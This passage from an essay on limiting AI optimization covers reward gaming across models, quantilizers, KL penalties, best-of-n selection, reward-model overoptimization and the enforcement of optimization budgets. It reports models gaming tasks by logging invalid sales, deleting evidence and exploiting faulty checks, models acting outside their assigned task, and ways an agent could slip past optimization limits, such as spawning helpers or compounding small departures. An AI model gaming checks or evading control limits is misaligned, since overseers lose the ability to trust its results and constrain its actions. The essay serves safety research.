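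Changes other than effort had clearer effects. In four pairs of open models, reinforcement learning for reasoning raised the rate of gaming by 32% to 170%. Telling a model not to use the particular exploit brought gaming almost to zero in the sales setting but helped less in programming. In the data-entry setting, telling the model to skip a task it couldn't do reduced the rate to below 3% for every model except Grok 4, where it was 7%. These instructions worked partly because the researchers already knew which exploits to mention, which a developer usually wouldn't know.

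The experiment measures how often a model games a task, which is only part of what mildness means. It counts a model that logs one invalid sale and stops the same as one that logs fifty and deletes the evidence. The settings were also short, with no long programming projects or extended computer use, where a strong optimizer would have the most room to go too far.

Gaming often takes less computation than honest work, which probably makes the results less clear. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang and colleagues (2026) use this difference to detect gaming by measuring how much reward a model can earn with only part of its chain of thought. A model that is solving the problem needs most of its reasoning to answer well, while one that has found a shortcut earns a high reward after a small fraction of it. This method improved on their strongest chain-of-thought monitor by more than 65% on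 math problems and more than 30% on programming.

A length penalty favors a short exploit over a longer honest solution if both pass the check. Suppose the honest solution takes 4,000 tokens and the exploit takes 400. Ordinary training rewards them equally. Under Aggarwal and Welleck's reward for a maximum length, with the maximum set to 4,000 tokens and $\alpha$ at 0.0003, the honest solution gets 0.5 and the exploit gets 1. Their experiments used problems with known answers, so a model couldn't exploit a faulty check this way. In programming and office work, where checks are imperfect, the same reward could teach a model to look for loopholes.

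A penalty on tokens might instead reduce gaming, because some exploits are long. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that several sources have seen exploits become more complex and take more steps, and that models often reason explicitly about how they will be graded. A penalty should discourage an exploit that needs a lot of planning more than one that takes a single line. Its overall effect would depend on which kind is more common in the agent's work, and nobody seems to have trained the same model with and without a length penalty and compared how often each version games its tasks.

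The figures companies publish on their models' conduct rarely show whether it changes with effort. Mediasat's *Google launches Gemini 4 Neon for coding and science tasks* (2026) reports that Google's new model took actions outside its assigned task in 0.09% of cases in safety tests, or about one in 1,100. Neon has four thinking levels, but the report gives a single rate for all of them. Separate rates would be a useful test of whether the model stays closer to its task when it uses less computation.

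### What a fixed cap allows as prices fall

Instead of pricing computation, a designer could put a fixed limit on what an agent may spend per task, but the ability that a fixed amount of money buys has been growing very fast.

*How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, compares two models on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini at high effort needed about 43 million tokens to solve roughly 27% of them. By December, GPT-5.2 at low effort reached the same score with about 5 million. The newer model's tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold in those eight months. Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given score generally falls very roughly five- to tenfold per year.

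In September, Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI made a more detailed estimate. They looked for the cheapest model that could reach each score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. The cost of a fixed score fell by about 47% per quarter, or 13-fold per year, according to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*. In one of their examples, recounted in Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, OpenAI's o3 scored about 81% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of doctoral-level science, for about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for 0.04 cents per question, a 725-fold reduction.

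If that rate continued, a cap of $10 per task would allow work that costs $130 today after one year, and work that costs $1,690 today after two. The designer would have to lower the cap to 77 cents after one year and 6 cents after two to hold the agent at its present level. How much optimization power the agent would gain under a fixed cap depends on how the cost rises with each added bit. A blind searcher with 13 times as many draws gains fewer than four bits, while a method that spends a fixed amount per bit can reach 13 times as many bits.

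The cost of an AI ability falls fastest when the ability is new. Emberson and Roodman found that the cost of achieving a given score falls by about 66% per quarter just after a model first reaches it, and by about 32% per quarter two years later. A spending cap that puts the most advanced abilities out of reach will therefore do so only briefly, and these are the abilities a cautious designer has the least experience with.

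A cap on computing operations would loosen over time, but more slowly than a cap on dollars. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the performance of AI chips per dollar has grown by 49% per year since 2023, which explains a factor of only about 1.5 out of the 13. The remaining factor of almost 9 comes from better models, software that runs them more efficiently, and changes in what sellers charge. Emberson and Roodman suggest that some of the early fall in price may come from competition reducing the premium on a new ability.

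A single release can change the trade-off between cost and performance within weeks. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models independently, found that Gemini 4 Neon scored slightly higher on the company's general index than Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, released three weeks earlier, and cost about 17% less per task. Mediasat reports that Neon also ranked first on the company's index of coding agents. A spending limit set in October to fit Carbon was therefore slightly higher than necessary by November.

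According to Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*, Neon can direct several copies of a smaller model, Hydrogen, that work in parallel. A cap on Neon's own tokens would miss the tokens those copies use. Delegation is already an ordinary product feature, so a cap has to account for it.

All of these figures describe test scores, which don't measure optimization over the world in bits. A GPQA question has four possible answers, so a correct answer is worth 2 bits against guessing, but those 2 bits don't measure how improbable a state the same model could bring about in a power grid or a stock market. Epoch AI also warns that developers may train models for the tests, and that a good score isn't the same as useful work. Falling prices make it likely that a fixed budget buys a stronger agent each year, but they don't show how much stronger it is in bits.

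A post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, uses data from METR to examine how AI agents perform when they may spend only a set fraction of what a person would cost for the same task. METR rates a task by how long it takes a skilled person, and a model's *time horizon* is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Even when spending was limited to 1/32 of the human cost, time horizons doubled about every three months, barely more slowly than without a limit.

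This limit rises with the length of the task. For someone who costs $100 an hour, it is about $3 for a one-hour task and $50 for a 16-hour one, so it is looser than a fixed cap. But the post also finds that, among the tasks that models complete, longer ones don't cost more relative to human work than shorter ones. At that pace, an agent under this limit would have gone from one-hour tasks to 16-hour tasks within a year without ever spending more than 3% of what a person costs.

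## Would charging for optimization itself work better?

A penalty on computation stops restraining an agent once the agent finds a shortcut. A designer could instead restrict how far the agent's choices may depart from a baseline distribution, which would limit what the agent can achieve with the shortcut. Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer*, from a paper for a 2016 workshop on AI and ethics, sets a fixed limit. Developers of language models do something similar by penalizing KL divergence.

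### How a quantilizer chooses

A quantilizer needs a baseline distribution over actions, a utility function and a fraction $q$. The baseline could be the probability that a person in the agent's place would take each action. The agent then chooses in three steps:

1. It ranks the possible actions by expected utility.
2. Starting from the best, it keeps actions until they make up a fraction $q$ of the baseline's probability.
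3. It picks one of these at random, in proportion to their baseline probabilities.

Suppose the task is to get a car painted pink, and the baseline is the plans that a thousand human contractors would follow, all equally likely. If $q$ is 1%, the agent keeps the ten highest-scoring plans and picks one at random. The paint job will probably be unusually good, but the plan will still be one that a contractor would have followed.

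The quantilizer multiplies the probability of every action it keeps by $1/q$ and never takes the others. Its KL divergence from the baseline is therefore $\log_2(1/q)$, which is 6.6 bits at $q = 1\%$.

This also limits the harm it can do. Let $c(a)$ be the harm that action $a$ causes, a number that is never negative and that the designer doesn't have to know. If $p(a)$ is the action's baseline probability, the baseline's expected harm is $h = \sum_a p(a)\,c(a)$. The quantilizer's probability $p_q(a)$ is never more than $p(a)/q$, so

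$$\sum_a p_q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \sum_a \frac{p(a)}{q}\,c(a) = \frac{h}{q}.$$

At $q = 1\%$, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 100 times the baseline's. If the contractors would cause a disaster in one job in a million, the quantilizer causes one in at most one job in 10,000. It reaches that rate only if every disastrous plan is in the top 1%. If disasters are unrelated to the score, the rate stays at one in a million.

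In its summary of the paper, MIRI adds that quantilizing is the best strategy with this kind of guarantee. An agent that doesn't know which actions are harmful has to allow for all the harm coming from one action. To guarantee at most 100 times the baseline's expected harm, it therefore can't make any action more than 100 times as likely as the baseline does. A 1% quantilizer gets the most utility within that limit by raising the best action to 100 times its baseline probability, then the next best, and so on until it has no probability left to assign.

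Arbital describes the same idea as a game against an adversary who can make some outcomes arbitrarily bad, as long as the baseline's expected result stays tolerable. The adversary can do the most damage to outcomes that are very improbable under the baseline. If an agent aimed for one such outcome, the adversary could easily ruin the result, so the agent does better to spread its choices over many good outcomes.

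### Shortcuts and helpers

The proof holds however the agent ranks its actions and however long this takes. In the ticket machine described earlier, a player that could find the top ticket in one step took it at every price below 1, which amounted to about 40 bits of optimization. A 1% quantilizer with the same ability would pick at random among the tickets above 0.99. A better algorithm might rank the tickets more accurately, but the quantilizer would still have to choose from the whole top 1%.

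The limit is just as strict when the shortcut is harmless. Suppose a friend gives the agent an eight-character password and the baseline is random typing. The agent knows the password but can type it with a probability of at most 100 in 218 trillion. To make the agent useful, the designer would need a baseline in which people who have received a password usually type it.

Building a helper is an action too, so the bound covers it. If the baseline would build an unrestrained maximizer once in a billion tasks, a 1% quantilizer builds one at most once in ten million, however easy the maximizer is to build and however much it would raise the agent's utility. MIRI presents this as an advantage over satisficing, because building a maximizer isn't necessarily a good way to pick at random from the top 1% of ordinary actions.

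This protection depends on delegation being rare in the baseline. Suppose the baseline is the behavior of software engineers who hand one task in twenty to a powerful AI agent, and those tasks turn out best. Every action in the quantilizer's top 1% may then be to hand the task over. The bound still holds, but $h$ now includes whatever harm such agents do when engineers use them.

An approximate quantilizer is simple to build if the designer can sample from the baseline. For example, the program can draw 1,000 actions, score them and pick one of the ten best at random. Training a system to behave this way without so much sampling is harder. One participant in a discussion in the research group Forethought's newsletter called this an open problem.

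### The choice of baseline

A bound of $100h$ is reassuring only if $h$ is very small, and the safest baselines tend to be useless. Marklund and colleagues imagine a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network, which will probably fall over and lie there. A quantilizer that chose from the best 1% of this baseline's behavior would probably still fall over.

Human behavior is a more useful baseline, but people sometimes do great harm. If an ordinary action has a one-in-a-billion chance of destroying something worth a trillion dollars, then $h$ is \$1,000 per action, and a 1% quantilizer is guaranteed only to keep expected harm to at most \$100,000 per action. According to MIRI, Taylor found that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

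The guarantee also limits how much good an agent can do. If a person would hit on a working design once in a million attempts, a 1% quantilizer produces it at most once in 10,000. Arbital raises this problem for long-run outcomes, where a quantilizer would seem to aim for something less good if a good future is very improbable given how things stand. An agent meant to cure cancer might need more than the 6.6 bits of a 1% quantilizer, but each extra bit doubles the harm that the guarantee allows.

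Taylor suggests easing this trade-off by requiring low impact only within a chosen domain. The agent could then achieve more of what the designer wants without as large an increase in the harm it might do in that domain.

### Repeated choices

The bound applies to a single choice, and the factor can multiply over repeated choices. Suppose a disaster requires three particular actions in a row, each with a baseline probability of one in a thousand. The baseline takes all three once in a billion attempts. A 1% quantilizer can take each action one time in ten, and so all three once in a thousand attempts. Three choices at about 6.6 bits each can therefore make the disaster a million times as likely, a total of about 20 bits.

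If each action causes harm separately and doesn't affect later ones, the factor stays at 100. But an agent that plans ahead is useful mainly because its actions work together, and when they do, harmful combinations can become far more likely.

A designer can avoid the multiplication by having the agent quantilize once, over complete plans. The agent then has 6.6 bits for the whole plan. If the plan has 1,000 steps, that averages 0.0066 bits per step, which may be too little to accomplish much. MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games and lists finding a remedy as an open research question.

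### KL penalties and best-of-*n*

Developers already limit optimization when they train language models on human feedback. They first train a *reward model* to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Then they train the language model to maximize

$$E_{\pi}[r] - \lambda\, D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score, $\pi$ is the distribution of the trained model's answers, $\pi_0$ is that of the original model, and $\lambda$ is the price of a bit of KL divergence. Ortega and Braun used the same formula to describe the cost of deliberation. Here the penalty has a different purpose. The reward model is most reliable on answers like those it learned from, so developers want to keep the language model close to them.

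Goldilocks' Law, the theorem about finding the right amount of optimization pressure, also uses a KL penalty. The agent that Marklund and colleagues analyze knows exactly how its environment works and can find the best policy for any proxy, so only the penalty holds it back, not a lack of computation.

Another common method, *best-of-n*, trains nothing. It is the blind search described earlier that keeps the highest-scoring of $n$ answers. To find its KL divergence, give each answer a rank $u$, the share of the original model's answers that score lower. A single random answer is equally likely to have any rank from 0 to 1. The best of $n$ answers has probability density $n u^{n-1}$, so its divergence is

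$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \ln\!\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The natural logarithm gives this in *nats*, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. For 16 answers, the divergence is 1.84 nats, or 2.6 bits. It can be lower if some answers tie or repeat, so the formula is an upper bound in general.

Best-of-$n$ also limits expected harm, as a quantilizer does. It can return an answer only if that answer is among the $n$ draws, which happens with probability at most $n$ times the answer's baseline probability, so its expected harm is at most $nh$. A quantilizer with $q = 1/n$ has the same bound and gets a somewhat better result, because its choice is on average in the middle of the top $1/n$ of answers, while the best of $n$ draws is on average near the bottom of that range.

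### What happened to true reward

The experiment described earlier comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), in which Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that the gold score, which stood in for human judgment, rose and then fell. They used GPT-3 models, which are now long out of date. They trained proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 100,000 pairs of answers labeled by a gold model with 6 billion parameters.

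With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. For best-of-$n$, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and falls back to its starting value at $d = \alpha/\beta$, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. For reinforcement learning (RL), the score returns to its starting value at about 7.4 times the divergence at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using up to 1,000 answers per question, and it still predicted the results when they tested it with up to 60,000, a KL divergence of about 14 bits.

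A bit of KL divergence changed the gold score less in reinforcement learning than in best-of-$n$, so the score took much more divergence both to peak and to decline afterward. Best-of-$n$ stays close to the original model, and its divergence grows with the logarithm of $n$. Reinforcement learning builds each change on the previous one, and without a KL penalty its divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. The methods looked more alike when the researchers plotted the gold score against the proxy score.

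Gao and colleagues concluded that KL divergence shouldn't be used to compare how much different methods optimize. Some changes to a model raise its divergence without affecting either score, and a small, targeted change can alter its behavior a great deal. A KL limit that is right for best-of-$n$ may therefore be too tight for reinforcement learning.

In this experiment, a KL penalty raised the model's proxy score at each level of divergence but did not measurably improve its gold score. The penalty acted like stopping training early. The researchers warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

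A language model with 6 billion parameters and one with 1.2 billion reached their highest gold scores at almost the same KL divergence. A KL budget that suits a weak model might therefore suit a stronger one, though two sizes of one old model are not much evidence.

The pattern also appears in training that skips the reward model and learns directly from people's comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula fitted these methods well when GPT-4's judgments replaced the gold score. Models can raise their scores in such training by writing longer answers. Correcting for length changed the trade-off but didn't stop the decline, and may have made it worse.

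### How large a budget?

The right budget depends on how much the designer knows about people's preferences. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* models the possible answers as having independent, normally distributed true rewards with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the designer has $M$ comparisons and a fraction $p$ of all answers is relevant to any one question, then an agent with a KL budget of $K$ nats can improve on the baseline by at most

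$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

A larger budget helps only until $K$ reaches the logarithm of the amount of relevant data. Beyond that point, the data can't reliably guide further optimization, and the agent risks exploiting the proxy's errors. A hundred times as many comparisons would support only about 6.6 more bits of optimization.

The bound holds for any method of fitting the proxy to the data. To test the predicted pattern, the researchers had a 70-billion-parameter gold model compare up to 300,000 pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts and trained smaller proxies on the results. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in performance.

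### Separating the two limits

In best-of-$n$, the number of answers sets both the computation and the optimization, so a developer can't change one without the other. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, show why this is a problem. Leaving out constants and logarithms, their bound on how far the chosen answer falls short of a good one is

$$\frac{A}{n} + \varepsilon\sqrt{n}.$$

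Here $\varepsilon$ is the reward model's typical error, and $A$ is larger when the original model rarely writes good answers. The first term falls with more answers because they are more likely to include a good one. The second rises because they are also more likely to include a bad one that the reward model overrates. With $A = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the bound is about 1.0 for 10 answers, 0.2 for 100 and 1.0 for 10,000.

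Their alternative has one setting for the number of answers and another for how far to depart from the original model. It replaces KL divergence with *chi-squared divergence*, which depends on the square of each probability ratio and so penalizes large ratios much more heavily. The method chooses an answer $y$ with probability

$$\pi_0(y)\,\max\!\left\{0,\ \frac{r(y) - t}{\beta}\right\},$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty and $t$ is a cutoff that makes the probabilities add up to 1. An answer's probability ratio therefore grows in a straight line with its score. If scores run from 0 to 1 and $\beta$ is 0.05, no answer becomes more than 21 times as likely as before. Under a KL penalty of the same strength the ratio grows exponentially, and it can reach about 485 million.

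Huang and colleagues tested both methods on grade-school math problems, with a small language model and up to 8,192 answers per problem. With the weakest of four reward models, best-of-$n$ first improved and then got worse, ending 5.6% below the model's accuracy without selection. The new method ended 0.9% above that baseline, which was within the margin of error, and its accuracy didn't fall as the number of answers grew. With the largest reward model, both methods gained 12% to 13%.

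The comparison somewhat favors the new method, because the researchers chose its best penalty for each task but kept best-of-$n$ at 8,192 answers. Many of the differences on other tasks weren't statistically significant. Still, with the weak reward model, the penalty on optimization kept the proxy score from rising past a set level even as the program did more and more computing, which a limit on computation can't do.

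### How a KL limit fails

KL divergence is an average over everything the agent might do, so it can stay small even when one outcome becomes many times more likely. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that, for this reason, a KL limit can fail completely if the proxy's errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential.

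Imagine an outcome with a baseline probability of $2^{-40}$, or about one in a trillion. An agent behaves normally 99.9% of the time and produces this outcome the remaining 0.1%. The KL divergence is about

$$0.001 \times \log_2\frac{0.001}{2^{-40}} \approx 0.03 \text{ bits}.$$

Now suppose the proxy score follows a *Pareto distribution* with exponent 2, so that the probability of a score above $s$ is $1/s^2$. An outcome as rare as $2^{-40}$ then scores about $2^{20}$, or a million. If the agent produces such an outcome in 0.1% of cases and does no better than before in the rest, its average score rises from 2 to about 1,050 with 0.03 bits of optimization.

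Moving probability to a still rarer outcome raises the average score more and uses fewer bits. Moving one millionth of the probability to an outcome of baseline probability $2^{-80}$ takes 0.00006 bits and adds about 1.1 million to the average score. Kwa and colleagues prove that this works for every heavy-tailed distribution with a finite average. For any target score and any KL limit above zero, some distribution stays within the limit and has an average score above the target. The high score may come entirely from the proxy's error, so the true result needn't improve.

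The same trick achieves almost nothing with a *light-tailed* distribution, such as the normal distribution. An outcome as rare as $2^{-40}$ is only about seven standard deviations above average, so producing it 0.1% of the time raises the average by 0.007 standard deviations. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty enough can raise the true quality of the result to any level.

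A quantilizer closes this loophole by limiting the probability ratio of every action. Suppose only one action leads to the one-in-a-trillion outcome. A 1% quantilizer takes it at most once in 11 billion attempts. An agent under an ordinary KL limit of 6.6 bits, the same divergence as the quantilizer's, could take it 18% of the time. The quantilizer also uses only the ranking of actions, so it is no more likely to take the top action if that action scores a million than if it scores slightly above the next best.

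Kwa and colleagues tested whether the scores from two open reward models have heavy tails. The scores of answers written by a language model looked roughly normal. They also searched for strings with unusually high scores. Producing the best one 1% of the time would have required 13.35 nats of divergence and raised the average score by only 0.026, far less than ordinary selection would achieve with the same divergence. The scores therefore seem to have light tails, but nobody can search all of the more than $10^{2000}$ possible strings to confirm this.

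Light tails don't fully explain the earlier results either. If errors were light-tailed and independent of quality, optimizing harder shouldn't have lowered the gold score in the 2022 experiments. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on quality, so that answers exploiting the proxy also tend to be worse. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why training on human feedback works as well as it does.

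Capping the reward would remove the heavy tail, but it could introduce a new error where the true payoffs are heavy-tailed, as profits from trading stocks are. An agent whose reward was capped for both gains and losses would treat a loss far beyond the cap as no worse than one at the cap.

### What an enforcer has to know

Enforcing any of these limits requires calculating how far the agent has departed from the baseline. This is fairly easy for a language model's text, because the original model assigns a probability to every token, and the enforcer can compare it with the trained model's. For the coding agent that maintains an energy grid, the enforcer might instead want to limit how improbable the grid's condition becomes, which requires a baseline for the grid.

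Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, define such a baseline as the course of events if nobody deploys the agent, including whatever people would go on doing without it. They note that a designer may be unable to write this down, either because they don't know how the world works or because they know but haven't had the time and energy to specify it. An enforcer for the grid would need to predict the weather, demand and equipment failures, as well as the decisions of the staff who would otherwise do the agent's work.

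The baseline also has to stay fixed. The reinforcement-learning method in the 2022 experiments had a built-in penalty for moving away from a *recent* version of the model. This slowed the model's departure from the original but did not limit how far it could eventually go. If a company uses each new model as the baseline for the next, ten rounds of 6.6 bits can make a harmful action $100^{10}$ times as likely.

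A limit per step has the same weakness. At 0.1 bits per token, a 1,000-token answer can depart from the baseline by 100 bits, so the enforcer has to add up the divergence over everything the agent does.

The enforcer also needs the agent's preference ordering to count bits of optimization power. KL divergence doesn't require one, but it includes differences that don't matter. An agent that ends every email with the same meaningless string of 20 letters departs by 94 bits from a baseline that picks those letters at random. Counting only improvements would exclude the string, but the enforcer would then have to know what the agent counts as an improvement. If training has given the agent an unintended goal, an enforcer who measures progress toward the intended one may see almost no optimization.

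If the world responds to the same actions in the same way, the outcomes can't diverge from the baseline by more bits than the agent's complete sequence of actions does. An enforcer can therefore limit the divergence of outcomes without predicting any of them. But a divergence of a few bits can still cause great harm, as with the switch that saves or destroys the world. If the original model fairly often makes small edits like changing one digit in a grid's safety threshold, a tight limit will still allow them.

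To judge whether a limit is safe, someone has to estimate the baseline's expected harm $h$, which requires a scale for harm. Marklund and colleagues propose a scale that runs from the value of the future without the agent down to the value of a future unrelated to human preferences. An agent's harm is how far it moves the future down this scale. If the top is worth 100 and the bottom 0, a robot that knocks over a vase might lower the value to 99.99, while an agent that lowers it to 10 has destroyed most of the future's value. Using this scale still requires forecasting the consequences of the agent's actions.

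Measuring strong optimization can take far more computation than doing it. The enforcer might try to measure optimization power by simulating the baseline many times, which is again blind search. It would need about a trillion runs on average to see even one result as good as a 40-bit outcome, even if the agent found that outcome in a single step.

A low limit is easier to check. If a result beats all of 1,000 baseline runs, it is almost certainly in the top 1%. But a properly working 1% quantilizer would also do this about one time in ten, so the enforcer has to look at a series of results before accusing the agent of breaking the limit.

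If the enforcer counts only the agent's own actions, starting a helper may take very few bits, and nothing the helper does afterward counts. Arbital says that the optimizing power of anything the agent creates, on purpose or as a side effect, should count toward the agent's total. A measure based on outcomes includes the helper's optimization automatically, since an improbable state of the grid is equally improbable whether the agent or its helper caused it. But the enforcer has to either wait until the helper has finished or predict what it will do. If the enforcer waits, the blackout may happen before it can measure how strongly the helper was optimizing.
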